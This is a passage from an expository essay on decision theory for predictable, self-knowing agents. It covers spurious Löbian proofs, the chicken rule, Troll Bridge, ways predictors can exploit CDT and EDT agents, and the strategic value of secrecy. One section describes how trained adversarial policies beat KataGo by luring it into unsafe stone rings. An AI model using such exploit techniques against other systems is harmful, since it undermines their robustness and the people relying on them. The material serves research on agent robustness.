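In some problems, though, predicting its own choice affects what an agent should do. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Someone has a chance to shoot a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion found in 30% of people makes their hands tremble, so they miss, but it also gives many of them the nerve to shoot. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

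At first, shooting seems worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so someone sure of shooting should value it at −5. Someone sure of not shooting has only a 12.5% chance of having the lesion, and should value shooting at 7.5. Each decision therefore gives the agent a reason to reverse it. Joyce's solution is that the agent should keep revising its probability of shooting, and what this implies about the lesion, until the two options look equally good, which happens when the lesion is 50% likely. If the agent takes the figures of 70% and 10% to apply to itself, its probability of shooting is then 40%, and it may rationally do either. An agent that assigned no probability to its own act could not use this evidence.

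### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong in a very easy decision, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants as much money as possible and runs the following program:

    search for a proof that taking $5 brings more than taking $10
    if there is one: take $5
    otherwise: take $10

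The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though the agent gets whichever bill it takes. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
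3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is also true. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof.
6. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Nothing in it is false, so the agent won't find a mistake by checking it. Thinking for longer doesn't help either. If the agent had stopped before reaching the proof, it would have taken the $10.

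The agent goes wrong by reading "if I take the $10" as formal logic does, as a material conditional, in which "if A, then B" means only "either A is false or B is true". If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in this sense, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". To choose well, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, which is a counterfactual question. Liu and Price quote a passage in which Frank Ramsey reads "If I do *p*, *q* will result" as a material conditional. Ramsey adds that it differs from ordinary cases because the agent has the power to make *p* true or false, rather than trying to discover whether it is true. The agent in the five-and-ten problem overlooks this difference and treats the fact that it won't take the $10 as information about what the $10 is worth.

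People can have equally absurd thoughts without being harmed by them. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option and keeps the agent from taking it.

### Changing the order of the search

The program above takes the $10 only by default. A more even-handed program would search for proofs of what taking each bill yields, starting with the shortest, and then take the bill that looks better. In the simple version of the problem it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the payment came from a complicated calculation with the same result, the shortest proof would bypass the calculation and be spurious.

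*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines agents that know the order of their own search. For each action, such an agent searches a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose the list for the $5 bill begins with $5 and the list for the $10 bill begins with $0. If the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove any payoff for taking it, so it would record $0 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that it won't take the $10, and it takes the $5.

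Now suppose both lists begin with a payoff larger than any real one. If the agent could prove that it won't take a certain bill, it would record this payoff for that bill and then take it, contradicting the proof. This is impossible if the proof system is sound, so there is no such proof, and the agent records the true payoffs and takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that only an order that starts each list with the highest possible payoff, or something higher, guarantees the best result for this kind of agent.

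### Acting against one's own predictions

That order of search has the same effect as a rule Vladimir Nesov suggested earlier. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. As long as the proof system is sound, the rule ensures that no such proof exists, so the agent never has to act on one.

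The same idea bears on whether anyone else can predict a free agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that others can't always do so, even with full information about the agent and its situation. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who does the opposite of whatever they are told they will do. A predictor can still be right about this person, but only by keeping the prediction secret. An agent with the chicken rule likewise does the opposite of whatever it proves about its own choice.

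Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. Garrabrant raises a more technical problem in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of part of *Embedded Agency*. The rule assumes that the agent can prove everything that follows from what it has proved. An agent that doesn't meet this assumption might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply, and the spurious argument could still succeed.

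### Uncertainty and exploration

An agent can never be quite sure that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% certain of being in the five-and-ten problem can still make the whole spurious argument conditional on being in it. Uncertainty does prevent division by zero in EDT's formula, but it doesn't make the resulting estimates sensible. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always turns left. It believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong, so it expects turning right to be terrible. If that is why it turns left, its reasoning has failed, even though every probability in it is well defined.

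A stronger remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience what the $10 is worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which resembles the chicken rule. Garrabrant warns that some experiments, such as an agent shutting itself off, are irreversible.

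Even safe experiments can mislead, because an unpredictable action may have different results from the same action done as a policy. Suppose an agent that occasionally experiments applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as a one-off. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent normally stole, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire someone else.

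Another approach is to give the agent probabilities for mathematical facts that it hasn't worked out, including facts about its own output. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its code should already know its action. A theory of logical uncertainty would drop that requirement. The agent could then assume that it takes the $10 and calculate what it should expect. Benson-Tilsen sees promise in this but notes that an agent that knows too much about its own probabilities may still deduce that it won't take some action. The chicken rule is also hard to adapt to this approach. In one framework, an agent that follows the rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

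### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem shows that spurious reasoning can survive the chicken rule. An agent can stay where it is and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10. But a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, and the agent will then get −10. The system is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe. Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule, and otherwise crosses only if it can prove that crossing brings 10. Its proof system can establish the following:

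1. Suppose there is a proof that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Either the chicken rule made it cross, which requires a proof that it doesn't cross, or it has a proof that it gets 10 if it crosses.
3. It can't get both 10 and −10, so a proof that it gets 10 would combine with the proof in step 1 to show that it doesn't cross. In either case, there is a proof that it doesn't cross.
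4. Under the chicken rule, such a proof makes the agent cross. The system can verify this, so it also proves that the agent crosses. The system is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if there is a proof that the agent gets −10 if it crosses, then it does get −10 if it crosses. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent stays and gets 0 instead of 10. It hasn't proved that it will stay, so the chicken rule is never triggered. Like the agent that always turns left, it regards the better action as a sign that its reasoning is faulty. Benson-Tilsen's guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that the agent can prove the true payoff of every action. To prove that crossing brings 10, the agent would have to prove that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

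Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, because the experiments then won't show that a deliberate crossing would be safe. An agent that uses probabilities has the same problem if it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses against its own expectations. If the agent could prove that crossing brings −10, it would expect −10, so crossing would go against its expectations and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing brings −10, as before.

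### Whether an agent has to be uncertain

These failures seem to support the weaker thesis that an agent must be unsure of its choice to make one. An agent that compares its options using conditional probabilities or provable conditionals does need to leave each option open. Hájek would avoid the division by zero by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as ratios. An agent can then assign a probability given an act it is certain not to perform, but this approach doesn't determine what that probability should be.

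People may not need to be unsure what they will choose in order to decide. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) describes a woman whose best friend is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident of it too, but she hasn't yet decided and still has to think through the reasons. Hieronymi argues that deciding is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, and that this has little to do with certainty. A person with a 30% chance of developing an unpreventable illness is uncertain whether it will develop but can't decide whether it does. The adoption, by contrast, is certain only because the woman will decide on it.

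She can deliberate despite her certainty because she doesn't need to know how likely she is to choose life without the child in order to consider what it would be like. A program can do something similar. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could look for proofs about what any program would get by taking the $10, instead of proofs about itself. The answer would still be $10 if the agent knew its whole code and had already worked out that it takes the $5, so full self-knowledge would do no harm.

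Benson-Tilsen doesn't adopt this method, because the aim is to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. An agent that imagines only its own action changing will defect against its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To avoid both mistakes, an agent has to know what else to change when it imagines acting differently. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its control and less similar agents as much less so, but they have no account of how quickly control should decrease as similarity does.

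## How predictable agents can be made to lose money

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in which each option looks wrong as soon as the agent expects to choose it. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo.

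Now suppose the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions of where he will be, and that he will die if and only if he is in the city the book names. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) assigns a value of 100 to living and 0 to dying. If the man thinks there is an 80% chance that the book names Aleppo, then under CDT staying in Damascus is worth 80 and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 20. But once he decides to stay, he has evidence that the book names Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. If he then decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks better again. Under EDT, if the book is infallible, both cities are worth 0, so he is indifferent.

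The man has no safe option, so the story doesn't show that following CDT makes him worse off. The story would be a stronger objection to CDT if he could walk away unharmed and following CDT prevented him from doing so.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer call one such case the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. Both know that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer can't make random choices she can't foresee.

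Any box he buys contains money only if she predicted wrongly. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses $0.25. An agent following EDT reasons this way and buys nothing.

When deciding what to buy, an agent following CDT doesn't treat its choice as evidence about the prediction. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller expected it to buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The agent therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. This is true whatever it believes about the prediction, so it always buys a box. Once it has paid, it does treat its purchase as evidence, and it values the box at only $0.75.

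The seller needs much less accuracy if she changes the prize. Suppose she is right with probability *a* and puts *x* dollars in the boxes. The agent is sure to buy if *x*/2 is more than 1, and she makes a profit on average if (1 − *a*)*x* is less than 1. Some *x* meets both conditions whenever *a* is above one half. At 51% accuracy, she could use $2.02. The agent would then expect to gain at least a cent by buying one of the boxes, but would lose about a cent on average.

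Rock-paper-scissors can work the same way. Suppose an opponent offers to pay a player $6 if she wins and collect $5 if she loses, and she knows from experience that she wins 30% of their games and loses 40%. On average, she loses 0.4 × 5 − 0.3 × 6 = $0.20 per game. But whatever she believes about her opponent's next move, the expected values of rock, paper and scissors add up to $1, because against any move, one of them wins $6, one loses $5 and one ties. At least one of them therefore seems worth 33 cents or more, so under CDT she should play.

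*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) points out that a CDT agent will keep entering a game like this, despite losing every round to a perfect predictor. Experience doesn't help, because the agent already knows how accurate the predictor is.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can't give that answer here, because the buyer could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that such offers are more likely than Newcomb's problem to arise in practice, because the seller makes money from them.

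### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer sometimes wins, so the offer alone is not a Dutch book, which is a set of offers that together guarantee a loss. The obvious way to turn it into one is to let the buyer return a box for a fee, but this works only if he doesn't foresee that he will return it. After selling a box, the seller offers to take it back and return the dollar, less 10 cents. The buyer now values the box at $0.75, so he accepts and is certain to have lost 10 cents. If he had predicted this, he would have known that buying a box would cost him 10 cents, and he wouldn't have bought one.

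In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, it doesn't. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He thinks about that purchase as an outside observer would, as something the seller has probably foreseen, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the purchase. This is a certain loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

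A buyer who wrongly believed on Monday that he would buy nothing would refuse to pay, then buy a box on Tuesday. He would gain $2 with probability 1/4 and lose $1 otherwise. Accurate self-prediction reduces the average loss by 5 cents and makes the loss certain. The buyer still loses money because all he can do with his prediction is pay to avoid Tuesday's purchase. An unexpected chance to commit himself on Monday wouldn't help, because the seller has already made her prediction and under CDT he would commit to buying one of the boxes. He would need to commit before Sunday, when doing so could still affect the prediction. Switching to EDT on Monday wouldn't help either if he knew he would follow CDT again on Tuesday.

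Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* repairs the first scheme by making the second deal available whether or not the agent accepts the first. In Death in Damascus, suppose that while choosing a city, the man can buy a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. If he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving, he expects to gain 0.5 from the bet. Once he has chosen, he is sure he will die, so he accepts 0.5 in return for promising to pay 3 if he survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whatever happens. Foreseeing the second deal gives him no reason to refuse the first, because he will be offered the second either way. Demski has since replaced this argument with a more general one.

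### Becoming unpredictable

A causal decision theorist could deny that anyone can predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit it. But any accuracy above one half is enough, so the agent would have to be completely unpredictable. Most rock-paper-scissors players aren't, and a deterministic program with known source code can't be. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

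The buyer might instead toss a coin that the seller can't predict. At least one box always contains $3, so on average choosing at random brings the buyer at least $1.50 and the seller loses at least 50 cents. But under CDT the buyer is at best indifferent between tossing the coin and simply picking a box, and he may break the tie predictably, such as by taking the first box. The seller can also remove the tie by adding a cent to one of the boxes.

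The seller can also empty both boxes when she sees the buyer toss the coin. Tossing it then causes him to lose, so under CDT he chooses a box without it, and she can predict his choice as before. If she only predicts whether he will randomise, and leaves both boxes empty when she expects him to, he may believe that they are empty and buy nothing.

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* gives the man in Damascus a coin whose result Death can't foresee. If Death's appointment book is infallible, everyone who picks a city without the coin dies, and half of those who toss it live. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously toss the coin, and even pay to do so. Solomon disagrees. If Death is waiting in the city the man would otherwise have picked, the coin cuts his chance of dying from 1 to 1/2, but if Death is in the other city, it raises that chance from 0 to 1/2. The man doesn't know which is true, so he may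 be indifferent. This reply is consistent with CDT, but it gives equal weight to the second case, which the man knows never occurs.

### Choices that stay best once foreseen

Another defence adds to CDT the condition that a choice must be ratifiable, meaning that CDT would still rank it best if the agent were certain of making it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, going to either city is not ratifiable, but a fifty-fifty gamble between them is, unless, as Paul Weirich suggested, Death can tell that the man is gambling and will find him wherever he goes.

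The Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable choice either. The following table shows what each option seems to be worth to an agent that is certain of its choice, if the seller's mistakes are divided equally between the other two predictions:

| The agent is certain that it will | First box | Second box | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Buy the second box | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
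| Buy nothing | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

Buying nothing is the only option that avoids a loss, but it also looks wrong to an agent that expects to choose it, because both boxes are full if the seller predicted that the agent would buy nothing.

In the accounts of Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, the agent keeps revising its beliefs about its own choice until they stop changing, as in Joyce's treatment of the bad king. The man in Damascus ends up assigning a probability of one half to choosing each city and a value of 50 to each.

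Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be in this settled state when it decides, and recommends choosing at random with the probabilities reached there. Joyce requires the agent to use all the free information that deliberation provides, then lets it pick any of the tied options. Armendt imposes neither requirement. He thinks CDT always gives the right advice for the agent's current beliefs, and that an agent can reasonably act before its beliefs settle if it runs out of time. He also thinks an agent can simply pick an option if it sees where its deliberation is heading.

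The agent still buys a box after its beliefs settle. The more it leans towards buying nothing, the more money it expects in each box, so the probability that it buys nothing falls to zero. It ends up equally likely to buy either box, and buying either one seems $0.69 better than buying nothing. But if the seller can predict which box it will pick 75% of the time, the agent loses $0.25 on average.

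Deliberation may also be inconclusive or harmful in itself. Khan finds that under one plausible specification, deliberation of the kind Huttegger describes gives no firm answer in Death in Damascus. Schwarz imagines a version in which Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who is left unsure of what they will do. The man should apparently commit to one city, although neither choice is ratifiable.

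### Caution as a defence

Solomon defends CDT by changing how the agent treats risk. He discusses Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater problem, in which an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If she expected the agent to take a box, she put all the money in the other one, and if she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each. Because the boxes always contain $100 in total, at least one of them seems worth $50 or more, so an agent following CDT takes it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong predictions, agents who take a box average $7.50.

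Solomon suggests that people prefer the envelope because they are cautious. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an option is worth its worst result plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose *r*(*p*) is *p*², and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Taking a box is then worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25, and the agent prefers the envelope. If it also deliberates until its beliefs settle, it becomes about 85% likely to take the envelope.

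This also helps with Spencer's *Two Rooms*, which resembles the Monday offer. An agent can take $35 in one room or face the Frustrater in another. An ordinary CDT agent takes the $35 because it expects that it would choose a box in the other room, even though it could take the $40 envelope there. A cautious agent that expects to take the envelope enters the Frustrater's room. Solomon doesn't say whether such caution about value itself is rational. Causal theorists who think it isn't can call preferring the envelope a mistake, but he admits that they then have no obvious answer to *Two Rooms*.

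Caution gives less protection in the Adversarial Offer. With the same weights, a box that has an even chance of containing $3 seems worth 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −$0.25 after its price, so the agent initially declines. But as it becomes more confident that it will decline, both boxes seem more likely to contain money. If the seller is right 75% of the time, the agent's beliefs settle when it is about 95% likely to buy. If she is right 80% of the time and puts $4.50 in each box she fills, the agent buys from the start, because buying one of the boxes always seems at least 12 cents better than declining. It then loses 10 cents on average.

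Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more effective change, which is to have the agent consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. If the first box is probably empty under one distribution and the second is probably empty under another, buying either box seems to lose money, so the agent buys nothing. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that brings $1,000 more than taking one under every distribution.

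### Accepting the loss

Some causal decision theorists may reply that their theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is distinctive about their theory. Even if the theory excluded such cases, predictable agents, such as computer programs, would still need some theory to follow.

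A better reply is that an agent can reasonably change its view over time, as a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem once it can no longer influence the prediction. But the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another commentary on Ahmed's book, describes a principle that makes this reply harder to defend. One argument for taking both boxes is that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. Ahmed argues that the reasons for this principle apply equally to sequences of acts. The buyer knows that paying on Monday leaves him 20 cents worse off than refusing both offers. A causal theorist who defends the payment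 must explain why the principle holds for single acts but not for sequences.

One could modify CDT so that the buyer follows on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on Tuesday is certain to be better than paying. But he would still buy a box, because even on Monday it's too late to affect the prediction. The modified theory can also make trivial decisions important. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent takes one box if it follows the policy it would have chosen before its first decision, but it would have taken both without the peppermint decision.

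*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) argues against CDT using another puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory of any earlier awakening. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of one half or one third. Christopher Hitchcock had already devised a Dutch book against CDT agents who answer one half, and the 2020 paper adds one against those who answer one third. It argues that CDT fails because it lets the value of outcomes the agent knows are impossible affect its choice. This also happens in the Adversarial Offer if the seller is infallible, because the $3 counts in favour of taking a box even though the buyer knows he will never find money in the box he takes.

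In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT in a related debate about agents who know the consequences of their choices in advance. Gallow argues that some of the supposed problems aren't problems at all, and that the rest are either old problems in a new form or problems for theories of what would follow if something were the case, rather than for CDT. Even if the Adversarial Offer is only a new form of Death in Damascus, the buyer has a safe option that the man in Damascus lacked.

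### Blackmail by bad news

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates a different weakness of EDT with an AI system that trades shares. The system has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read the system's code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either there is a scandal or the system would pay, but not both. In the message, the researcher explains all this and asks for the money.

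Once it has the message, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, even though paying can't prevent a scandal. A CDT agent refuses for that reason. The effect of each policy is as follows:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | Gets the message and loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
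| **Would refuse** | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The researcher collects an average of $99.6 million from an agent that would pay and nothing from one that wouldn't. The scheme is profitable because the researcher can learn from the agent's code whether it would pay.

Philosophers also call this XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". Casper argues that the tickle defence can't help EDT here, even if the agent has perfect self-knowledge. The message itself connects the agent's choice to the scandal, even when the agent knows its own desires. Casper adds that ratification doesn't help either, because an agent that expects to pay still regards refusing as a sign of scandal.

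The argument depends on extremely accurate prediction. Suppose the chance of scandal is 0.4% and the researcher is right about payers and refusers equally often. Unless the researcher is very rarely wrong, a message sent to an agent that refuses is more likely to result from a mistaken prediction than from a scandal. An EDT agent pays only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%. At 99%, refusing implies only a 28% chance of scandal and an expected loss of about $43 million, so the agent refuses. If the chance of scandal were 20%, the threshold would fall to about 90%. By contrast, a seller can exploit an ordinary CDT agent with any accuracy above 50%.

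Defenders of EDT can also reply that an agent may change its view over time. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would commit to refusing, since that would be evidence that it won't lose $100 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer group XOR blackmail with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent changes its view when it sees the million. The arrival of the message can likewise justify a change of view, but nothing comparable happens to the CDT agent between Monday and Tuesday. Defenders can add that among agents who have received the message, those who pay lose $50 million less than those who refuse.

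These replies explain why the agent pays, but they don't make it any harder to exploit. An EDT agent that foresaw that it would pay, and couldn't commit itself to refusing, would want a filter that deleted the message before the agent learned that it had arrived. The agent would pay up to $99.6 million for this filter, which would be useless to an agent that ignored the demand.

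## When it pays to be opaque or ignorant

The sellers and blackmailers profit from an agent because they can predict it, so hiding seems the obvious defence. How much the agent has to hide is clearest in a zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 from the mismatcher if the sides are the same and loses $1 to the mismatcher if they differ.

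A mismatcher who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of $0.20 a round to a matcher who knows this and always shows heads. If she tosses a fair coin instead, she breaks even on average whatever the matcher does. She can announce that she will toss it, as long as the matcher doesn't see how it lands.

### What has to stay secret

A fair coin isn't always the best choice. Suppose the matcher wins $3 when both coins show heads and $1 when both show tails, and loses $2 when they differ. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability *p*, the matcher averages 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 by showing heads and (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1 − 3*p* by showing tails. These are equal when *p* is 3/8, and the matcher then loses 12.5 cents a round with either side. The mismatcher's average result depends on what the matcher knows:

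| Mismatcher shows heads | Matcher knows the probabilities | Matcher sees each result first |
|---|---|---|
| **Half the time** | −$0.50 | −$2.00 |
| **3/8 of the time** | +$0.125 | −$1.75 |

John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions works like this. Let *x* and *y* be the two players' mixed strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they choose each action, and let U(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average payoff. Then

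max over *x* of min over *y* of U(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of U(*x*, *y*).

On the left side of the equation, the first player announces a mixed strategy and the second gives the best reply. On the right side, the second player announces first. Since the two sides are equal, announcing an optimal mixed strategy doesn't put a player at a disadvantage. A player can therefore safely publish its program's source code, provided the program draws its random numbers from a source the opponent can't read or reproduce. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer needed the same kind of random source.

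A player whose strategy isn't optimal has more to gain from hiding it. Game theorists call a strategy exploitable to the extent that an opponent who knows it can take advantage of it. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, found that Llama-2-70B, now an old language model, chose easily exploitable strategies when they simply asked it for moves. Its strategies improved when they had it respond repeatedly to simulated opponents.

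### Hiding mistakes in Go

Optimal play in Go does not require randomising, because the game is finite and both players see the whole board. A perfect Go program could publish everything about itself without giving opponents a way to exploit it, but an imperfect one that did so could help them find its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponent led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones that KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save them. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack worked even when KataGo used ten million steps of search for each move.

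KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 steps of search. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version used 65,536 steps. These win rates were lower than those against the original program, so the training made the attack harder without removing the weakness. Humans handle the same positions easily.

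Secrecy would probably have given KataGo only limited protection. The attackers learned by playing against a program that anyone could download, and they couldn't have trained directly against a hidden one. But one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat a range of other superhuman programs. A secret program built in a similar way would probably have had the same weakness, and an attacker could have practised on a public one. Secrecy would also have made it harder for outsiders to find and report the weakness.

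### Information that ruins a bargain

Learning something can also hurt an agent outside zero-sum games. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts, assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each and know that exactly one of them will lose it all, with equal chances. Each values wealth by its square root, so $100 is worth 10 and nothing is worth 0. Without sharing, each has an expected value of 5. If they agree to share whatever is left, each is certain to have $50, which is worth about 7.07.

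If somebody announces the loser before they sign the agreement, the other won't sign. One then gets 10 and the other 0, so the average is back to 5. Beforehand, each would pay up to $25 of the $50 to prevent the announcement, since a guaranteed $25 is also worth 5.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. He added that the information has some value if people can use it to redirect their investments. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar tradeoff, in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks through markets.

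Hirshleifer also showed that one person can profit from information that is useless to the group as a whole. In his example, each person will have 200 units of corn in a good state of the world and 80 in a bad one. If everybody learns the state early, prices adjust and nobody consumes more. But if only one person learns that the good state is coming, he can trade his claims to corn in the bad state for claims to corn in the good state at the old prices, and end up with 333 units.

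### Being informed and being known to be informed

Ann can also profit by secretly learning who will lose. She then signs the agreement only when she would be the loser, so she averages (7.07 + 10)/2, or about 8.54, and Ben's average falls to 3.54. Her knowledge hurts her only if Ben knows about it, because he then realises that she will sign only when he would do better to refuse. They make no agreement and both average 5.

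Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, because when Ann openly becomes informed, Ben's information changes too. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game and refines only one player's information. He proves that, within this game, the player can't be worse off in equilibrium if the others learn nothing new, including whether the player is informed. The others then behave the same way in either case, so the player could always act as if uninformed.

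Even under the theorem, a player can be hurt by the suspicion that she is informed. Suppose Ben thinks there is a probability *s* that Ann knows who will lose. If she is willing to sign, the chance that she will lose is 1/(2 − *s*), so refusing is worth 10/(2 − *s*) to him. This is more than 7.07 when *s* is above about 0.59. Below that level he signs, and Ann gets 8.54 if she is informed and 7.07 if she isn't. Above it he refuses, and she gets 5 in both cases. Being informed therefore never hurts Ann at a given level of suspicion, but she does worse when Ben is suspicious enough to refuse. If she is ignorant, she would then gain by proving it.

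People seem to understand that openly declining information can help them. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of participants two games and let each person decide whether to find out, for free, which one they would play. The other player learned of this decision before the game began. Participants recognised that declining could make the other player more cooperative, and they declined about as the theory of rational behaviour predicts.

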